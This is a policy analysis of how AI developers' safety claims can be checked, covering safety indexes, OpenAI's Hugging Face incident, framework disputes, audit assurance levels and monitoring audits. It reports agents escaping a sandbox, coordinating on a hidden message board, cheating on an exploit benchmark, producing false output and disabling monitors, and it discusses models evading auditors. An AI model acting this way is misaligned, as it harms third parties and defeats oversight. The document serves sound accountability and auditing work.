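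A company that never promised to describe its training data breaks no promise by keeping it secret, so a low transparency score is not in itself a disclosure gap in the strict sense. But the less a company publishes, the less outsiders can assess its other conduct from public documents. If Mistral had kept the same safety practices in both years but published much less about them in the second, researchers scoring it on public evidence would still have given it a lower score.

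### Grades from seven experts

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its index in July 2026, using evidence available by 3 June. It graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Its staff compiled the evidence from company documents, safety tests by outside researchers, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven experts in AI and its governance then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged these grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth none.

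| Company | Overall grade | Points | Answered the survey | Published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | No |

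(One sentence in the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+, but the results table has a C.)

The grades measure more than whether companies keep their promises. They also reflect how well models perform on safety tests, whether a company supplies armed forces, and whether it has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can disagree with that statement without breaking any commitment.

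The experts could also weight each indicator as they saw fit. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader can't see whether the seven experts largely agreed that Anthropic deserved a C+ or gave it very different grades. Wang and colleagues published their score and justification for every indicator, which makes their results much easier to challenge.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, averaging 1.83 points, while the four that did not answer averaged 0.58. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, much as the dirtiest of the Indian factories tended not to submit their audits. But answering can also raise a company's grade directly, because it gives the experts more to credit and is itself one of the 37 indicators.

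xAI stopped answering between the two latest editions, and its grade fell from a D to an F. The missing answers may have contributed, although the reviewers also criticised its conduct and its safety tests. Five companies had answered the previous survey too, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, so the total stayed the same even though the group changed.

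News reports let the reviewers go a little beyond companies' own accounts. Their assessment of whistleblowing comes closest to comparing policy with practice. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, though other companies had shared relevant details in the survey or elsewhere. The reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. In Meta's case, they cited its enforcement of an agreement that forbade criticism of the company. A company whose employees are too afraid to complain might generate no news reports, yet some reviewers counted the absence of reported incidents in favour of lower-ranked companies.

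For most other subjects, the institute says it "must assume official reports are truthful". Better marks for a framework or a testing programme therefore reflect what a company says about it.

### How independent are the scores?

Anthropic and OpenAI took the first two places in both the White House study and the Future of Life Institute's index, and Anthropic also had the highest-scoring framework in SaferAI's assessment. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the assessors used overlapping sources and methods. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts chose the grades. The White House study's scoring method came from the Transparency Index, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. If a company published a false statement, all of these assessors could give the company credit for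 it.

The same kind of evidence can also produce results that look very different. The institute's experts gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%. Anthropic rewrote the framework between the two assessments, but the experts did not think the rewrite had strengthened it overall, and one said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The difference in scores probably owes more to the scales than to the rewrite. Stelling and colleagues used a percentage of what a nuclear operator might promise, while the institute used a letter grade from a panel of experts. Both measures are reasonable, but neither can be converted into the other.

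Companies can also score worse for being candid. In the institute's survey, only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute criticised this and recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use earlier. The criticism seems fair, since a model can cause harm inside a company before its public release. But the other companies may have done the same or worse and avoided this criticism by not disclosing it. OpenAI's answer is probably among the more reliable in the survey, because the company had little to gain by inventing it.

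## What has been found when AI developers' safeguards were examined or failed?

An AI developer's public documents seldom show whether its safeguards work. Outsiders learn more when a safeguard's failure harms others, when the developer admits a mistake, or when it lets researchers inspect its systems.

If a developer said that a safeguard was in place and it was missing or broken, there is an implementation gap. But not every failure means that the developer claimed too much. Some promises are so unclear that people can't agree on whether the developer kept them, and some failures involve risks that no promise covered.

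### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated computing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task with little human help.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model kept for internal use and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released.

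OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, it had deliberately switched off some of the protections that its public products have, so their absence was not in itself an implementation gap. OpenAI was relying on the isolated environment, or sandbox, to keep the agents away from other people's computers.

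According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight. OpenAI says that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that the environment was isolated.

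Both statements could be true, because engineers who test a sandbox against known attacks learn little about attacks that nobody has thought of. But OpenAI also had weeks of warning before its agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

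| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
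| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack the next day and disclosed this on 21 July |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company announced it on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

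The staff who traced the June alert knew that agents were leaving each other messages, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July did not know that the message board existed. If a regulator had asked those leaders on 7 July whether the agents were under control, they might sincerely have said yes.

### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors that could probably have caught the agents. These monitors read the reasoning that a model writes while it works and flag anything suspicious. The company ran them on many of its most advanced training runs and on a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. A claim that OpenAI monitored its internal models would therefore have been right about much of their use but wrong about the test that led to the attack.

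OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a separate test, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT. Both results come from OpenAI itself. The first may also overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. The monitors might do worse against agents that misbehave in a new way.

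Whether OpenAI's conduct amounts to an implementation gap depends on what it had promised. If OpenAI told the public that it constantly watched its tests, its own report that it took a week to discover the attack contradicts that claim. If it had promised only to protect people from its released products, the promise did not cover the risk involved in this failure.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue the goals their developers intended) as of containment. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could not solve a task by honest means often kept trying other ways instead of stopping.

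Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the instructions the company gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell how clearly OpenAI told the agents to stay away from other companies' systems.

### What the outside investigators checked

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

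In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators found that agents most often joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly feared that it would fail them for cheating. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks. OpenAI's account emphasises agents looking online for solutions, but the investigators found that agents had worked out within hours how to generate the required answers, days before the attack.

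The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well the company had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes would work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its contents. OpenAI's claim about its monitors therefore remains a self-assessment, even though an independent report on the incident came out the same day. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but it hired those advisers itself.

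METR and Redwood took no payment for the work, but OpenAI influenced what they could find. Almost all of their data came from 7 to 13 July, so they could not examine the warnings in May or the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own network. They also could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

The evidence posed problems that factory or restaurant inspectors don't face. Agents had deliberately produced false output in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The investigators considered the examples they saw easy to recognise, and they found no sign that agents had managed to alter the underlying record. They couldn't read all the material in six days, so they relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. One AI-written summary didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly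 malicious.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about how safely it tests its models and of creating a public nuisance. Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

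An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. The company also cited the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. OpenAI may have a good argument about fairness, but these points do not rebut the allegation that its assurances were false when it made them. Other developers' failures would not make those assurances true, and improvements after July reveal little about what was in place before.

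The two sides also disagree about how forthcoming OpenAI has been. Bonta served the company with a subpoena about six weeks before he sued. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

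A court might eventually compare OpenAI's assurances with internal evidence from the same period, which is necessary to find an implementation gap. Until then, the lawsuit's claims are only allegations, which are weaker evidence than the failures OpenAI has admitted in its own report.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need extra safeguards?

An earlier dispute about OpenAI's safety framework involved no known attack. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that the company released in February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said this was the first release OpenAI was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but said it was "activating the associated safeguards".

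The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that some of the safeguards required by OpenAI's framework were missing. The journalist Beatrice Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that the framework requires protections against a highly cyber-capable model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

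The consequences of the two readings depend on what GPT-5.3-Codex could do:

| | Model lacks long-range autonomy | Model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reading | Extra safeguards not required | Extra safeguards required |
| The Midas Project's reading | Extra safeguards required | Extra safeguards required |

OpenAI needs to be right about both the wording and the model's capabilities. To assess the capabilities, it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It has admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out such autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

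Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This criticism seems reasonable, since a company that interprets its own rule when it wants to release a product has an incentive to choose the more convenient meaning. But OpenAI may have intended its reading from the start.

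The dispute has legal consequences because California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but under the law they work more like attestations.

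OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and has announced no finding. For now, the case is best treated as an unclear promise. It would become an implementation gap if an authority rejected OpenAI's reading, or accepted it but found that the model had long-range autonomy.

### Safeguards that depend on the test result

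The Hugging Face attack led to a similar argument about a higher level in OpenAI's framework. Fortune (2026) quotes Calvin as saying that the research model appeared to meet the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the framework requires safeguards before development can continue. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported Calvin's view.

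If they are right, the model had reached a level that required strong safeguards while OpenAI was still testing its abilities. A developer that chooses safeguards based on test results can't know which ones it needs until the test is over, and the test itself can be dangerous. OpenAI might therefore have followed its framework by waiting for the result and still have exposed other companies to harm. It is sensible to assume during testing that a new model might belong to the highest level, but a framework that applies only to known capabilities does not clearly require this.

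OpenAI has since introduced rules that partly close this gap. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When monitors raise an alert of the highest severity, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Both rules are specific enough for an outsider with access to OpenAI's logs to check.

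Installing monitors may not be enough. The Associated Press reports that, according to a lawsuit, OpenAI announced in October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company could truthfully say it had installed monitors on every test even if an agent had turned some off. An assessor would therefore need to check that the monitors had kept running, just as an inspector of a pornography site might ask when its age check was last off.

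### Mistakes that developers reported themselves

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The company said it had misconfigured the evaluations, whereas OpenAI's agents had defeated the controls around them. Anthropic's disclosure shows a difference between the safeguards its staff intended and those they had in place. That difference would be a clear implementation gap if Anthropic had told anyone that the tests could not reach real systems.

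On 31 August, Anthropic said it had responded by halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. An outside assessor could confirm these actions from the company's records more easily than a general promise to take more care. But a temporary halt shows only that Anthropic took the problem seriously. Someone would have to test the repaired environment to find out whether the problem could happen again.

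Developers have also admitted to smaller departures from their frameworks. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out standard techniques that might have slightly improved its models' performance. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Missing its own deadline was strictly an implementation gap, but probably not an important one. The weaker tests matter more, because a developer that underestimates its model's abilities may choose safeguards that are too weak.

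Outsiders could not easily have discovered either lapse from public documents, so Anthropic's admission is useful evidence and counts in the company's favour. It doesn't establish that there were no other lapses. Companies that used the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-reporting policy tended to disclose missing paperwork more readily than serious pollution, and an AI developer might do the same.

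A late safety report is easier for outsiders to notice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In 2023, the company had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases. Google said that it had tested the model before releasing it and that it considered the release experimental. During those weeks, people could use the model without being able to read about its risks.

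Google had not made the report public during those three weeks, but the delay does not show that it had skipped its safety tests. It is less clear whether Google broke a promise, because the White House commitment set no deadline for the report, and "experimental" could describe a small trial or a product that millions of people can use. A developer could remove this doubt by promising to publish the report on the day anyone outside the company first gets access.

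### Evidence in the developers' favour

Outside reviewers sometimes largely agree with a developer's own risk assessment. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 could cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work or otherwise acting against the company's interests. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR broadly agreed, though it disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument.

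METR's agreement is better evidence than a good score from researchers who have read only public documents, because METR could question Anthropic's staff and see some unpublished material. But METR reviewed an argument about one model, and a reviewer can agree that the stated safeguards would make a disaster unlikely without confirming that all of them are working.

METR reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review unpublished evidence for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which of the unpublished evidence METR made public. The published evidence may therefore not be typical of what METR saw, although METR could use everything it saw to reach its own judgement.

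There is also evidence that internal tests affect what companies release. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits during internal tests. If the report is accurate, the people who ran the tests were able to pass on bad results, and OpenAI acted on them despite having a commercial reason to release the model.

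The decision doesn't prove that the tests catch every dangerous model. OpenAI also made it after the Hugging Face attack, when it faced several investigations and had unusually strong reasons to be careful. A better test of its internal process would be whether it makes similar decisions without outside attention, but outsiders would rarely hear about them.

In response to the attack, OpenAI also paused some training of models it intended to release, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still delaying its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. Companies do not usually accept such delays merely to improve their image. But OpenAI took these steps after a failure, so they are evidence of how it responds to failure, not of whether its earlier claims were accurate.

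### Closing a gap by changing the promise

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Continuing to develop a model with inadequate safeguards while a competitor was close behind would have broken the old policy but might comply with the new one, even though the model would be no safer. The revision itself contains no evidence that Anthropic was in this position.

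Deleting broken promises can greatly raise a developer's compliance score. For example, an assessor would find that a hypothetical developer that kept seven of its ten promises had broken 30% of them. If the developer then deleted the three broken promises, the assessor would next find that it kept all of its promises, although its safeguards had not changed.

An assessor can avoid being misled by checking a company's conduct against both the promises in force at the time and its original promises, and reporting the two results separately. The first result is the fair basis for accusing the company of breaking its word, while the second better shows whether it has become more or less cautious. Neither is enough if the company has replaced a promise with one that reduces risk in a different way. For example, Anthropic's new policy relies more on published plans for improving safety and regular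 reports on risk, and an assessor would have to judge whether these are worth as much as the promise to pause.

Californian law allows developers to revise their frameworks. Johnston described its standard as low, since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, provided that it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. A company can therefore make the law less demanding for itself, without being dishonest, by announcing a weaker promise.

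OpenAI rewrote its framework after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, an article about a subpoena from the state. Alabama's lawyers defined the incident by referring to OpenAI's blog post "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026", and did the same for Hugging Face's technical report, apparently because they anticipated that the documents might change. Researchers comparing a developer's promises with its conduct should keep dated copies for the same reason.

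### Why incidents can't show how often developers fail

Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Even if the number is right, it doesn't show how often safeguards fail, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests they ran without an incident. The incidents also probably differ a good deal in severity.

The number of known incidents depends on how hard each company looks for them. Suppose that two developers each run 10,000 tests:

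| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which an agent escapes | 20 | 60 |
| Share of tests monitored | 100% | 10% |
| Escapes it would expect to find | 20 | 6 |

Developer B has three times as many escapes as Developer A but would report fewer than a third as many. Penalising companies by the number of incidents they disclose would therefore give Developer A a reason to monitor less.

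Reuters reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to favour transparency even when it was unsure whether an incident was significant. If it keeps this promise, it may report more incidents even as its safeguards improve.

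Incidents also differ from broken promises. A developer may suffer an attack that it never claimed it could prevent, or break a promise to test a model without causing any visible harm. Calculating an overstatement rate would require listing the developers' specific claims and checking all of them or a random sample. The cases here became public because an agent attacked someone, a watchdog complained or a company chose to disclose a problem, so they are not a random sample, and neither are the five US defence contractors whose cybersecurity the Justice Department investigated.

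Voluntary reviews have the opposite bias, because a developer that expects an unfavourable result can decline to take part. The four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* may have better safeguards than those outside it. Even so, The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR has urged developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A complete log would allow year-to-year comparisons at the same company if it also recorded how many tests the company ran and how many of those it monitored.

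## Who can verify an AI developer's claims, and with what access?

An outsider checking an AI developer's claims has to see things the company normally keeps private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a check would involve. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, is the founding director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of AI companies. According to The Decoder, AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies.

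### What an auditor needs

An auditor has to test the developer's models directly, including versions with the safeguards switched off, to see what could happen if the safeguards failed. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see internal records such as incident reports, decision logs and accounts of how the developer used its computing hardware. Interviews with staff can provide information that nobody wrote down. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count this against it, as a financial auditor would.

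Auditors also need to choose their own tests and publish what they find. METR has often had less freedom than this. METR (2025) reviewed the experiments OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b to test whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its text. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to approve the published account. The evidence OpenAI supplied for that evaluation included answers to a questionnaire, so an outside evaluation can rest partly on the developer's self-assessment.

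These terms aren't evidence that OpenAI changed any of METR's conclusions, but readers can't tell whether a criticism was removed before a report was approved. METR at least disclosed the terms, so readers can take them into account.

The auditor's pay should not depend on the result. Even then, Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still fear losing the next contract or future access. The auditors whom Indian factories chose and paid had the same incentive to report favorably. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors may own shares in the company or hope to work there later.

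Financial auditors limit their dependence on any one client, typically to 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor would find this hard, because only a few companies build the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and want the industry to find ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on it.

### Four levels of assurance

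Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after looking at very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every audit report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
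| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years | Every model, including its weights, and any record or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

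The main difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is that an AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mostly on direct evidence. An AAL-2 auditor might, for example, repeat some of the company's safety tests to confirm the results.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk one of the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough for rivals such as the US and China to rely on when checking each other.

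AAL-1 and AAL-2 could both fail to catch a company that sets out to cheat. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose engines detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. An AI developer could give auditors a safer model than the one its customers use. At AAL-2, auditors should compare statistical features of the two models to confirm they are the same, but the auditors could still miss a model the company never mentioned.

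An honest audit can also mislead if it covers too little. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled but never look at a research model that only employees use. A model of that kind carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The finding could also go out of date if engineers gave the chatbot access to a new tool the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes.

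### Checking a claim about monitoring

Suppose a developer claims, "We monitor every workload in which the model can use tools." A workload here means any run of a model, whether for training, testing or everyday work. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for training and testing its most capable models after the Hugging Face attack. The developer's claim is useful only if the company has a suitable monitor, runs it on every such workload and responds when it raises an alert.

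| What the auditor checks | Evidence | What a questionnaire could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The monitor's specification, test results, and a list of who can switch it off | A definition of "tool" that leaves out web searches |
| Coverage | An inventory of workloads and a random sample of their logs | Workloads the respondent has never heard of |
| Operation | Planted test cases, records of outages, and records of how staff responded to alerts | Alerts that nobody read |

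The auditor would first ask what the company means by "monitor", because a monitor that reads one in ten of an agent's actions might satisfy the company's own definition. The specification should also say whether the monitor can stop an agent or only alert someone.

To check the monitoring system's coverage, the auditor needs a list of all the workloads. Records of computing use are a better source than the system's own list, because every workload uses chips, but the system may list only the workloads that the company monitors. Brundage and colleagues caution that matching these records to workloads is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take some claims about computing use on trust.

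In an invented example, the list contains 200,000 workloads from the past month. The auditor picks 300 at random and finds a monitoring log for each of them. If 1% of the workloads had no monitoring, the chance of this happening would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the company monitored at least 99% of the workloads, but as many as 2,000 workloads, the other 1%, could still have gone unmonitored.

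A simple random sample is also likely to miss a small group of dangerous workloads. Suppose that 1,000 of the 200,000 are cybersecurity tests and that the company monitors none of them. The chance that the sample includes no cybersecurity tests at all is

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%.

OpenAI's monitoring before the attack had this kind of gap, so the auditor should sample each type of workload separately. If the company monitored none of its cybersecurity tests, checking one would reveal the problem.

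The logs can show that the monitor was running but not that it would recognise an agent trying to escape. To test this, the auditor could instruct an agent to contact a harmless website that the auditor controls, without warning the security staff. Suppose the auditor plants 50 such cases in monitored workloads and the monitor flags 45 of them (90%). Staff then stop the agent or correctly establish that it is harmless within 30 minutes in 36 of those 45 cases (80%). If the company monitors 98% of its workloads, the share of incidents that would get a timely response is about

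0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 71%.

The company's claim to monitor every workload would be almost true, yet nearly three in ten incidents would not get a timely response. The actual share could be higher, because the unmonitored workloads may be riskier than average and a real agent may be harder to spot than a planted one.

The auditor should also read a sample of real alerts and judge whether staff responded correctly. An auditor who checked only whether someone had answered promptly would not catch a missed warning like the one in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff let a flagged test continue.

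A questionnaire would produce much less evidence. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI about outside testing, the company named several organisations and said they had received early and final versions of its o3 model. Anyone could check this by asking those organisations. If the questionnaire had asked whether monitoring was in place, an executive could have answered yes in good faith without knowing that one team ran its tests on a separate system.

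Checking the monitoring claim properly would take an audit at about AAL-2, which includes samples of logs and records of computing use. An AAL-1 auditor might get little more than a written statement from the company.

### Secrecy, cost and the supply of auditors

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders this much access, because a leak could expose trade secrets or model weights, and an auditor might also work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. AI auditors could work in the same way, at the company's offices on monitored laptops. Software can also let an auditor test a model while each side keeps its secrets from the other. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

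Auditors need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. If the developer sees them, it can train the model on them, and the next audit will then measure very little.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. An AAL-1 audit might cost about as much as certifying a small defence contractor, which would be a heavy burden for a company with five employees but not for one that trains the most capable AI models. The audit would also take time from the engineers who know the systems best. For small developers, the cost might be a good reason to stay at a lower level.

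The shortage of auditors will probably be harder to overcome. After Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The six-day investigation at OpenAI supports his concern, because the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the evidence.

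Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors and having large professional firms work with specialists. They also propose limited legal protection for auditors, who might otherwise avoid the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. But a sector that grows quickly may recruit people before they are ready, a risk that the US defence department's certification programme also faced. Brundage and colleagues want a body to inspect AI auditors and withdraw their credentials if necessary, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

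Safety tests have limits that more access and more auditors would not fix. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that the results become less reliable when several AI agents work together. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran its tests as described and still not know how its agents will behave in real use.

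### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the US differ a good deal in how much evidence they make developers produce:

| Law | When | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Documents that the European Commission demands, and its own evaluations of models |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models, and reports of serious incidents |
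| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Standards for verification organisations and a registry of evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits |

The EU AI Act gives a regulator the most direct access. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer of general-purpose models. If these are not enough to determine whether the developer complies, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. The Commission can also use Article 92 to investigate the most serious risks. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever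 is higher.

The Commission's demands, like Ofcom's information notices, can't obtain records that a company never kept. An evaluation of the model could make up for some missing documents, but not for missing logs of how staff responded to alerts. The EU's code of practice partly fills the gap for developers that follow it. Koivula and Tlaie note that it requires them to arrange an independent assessment in certain situations.

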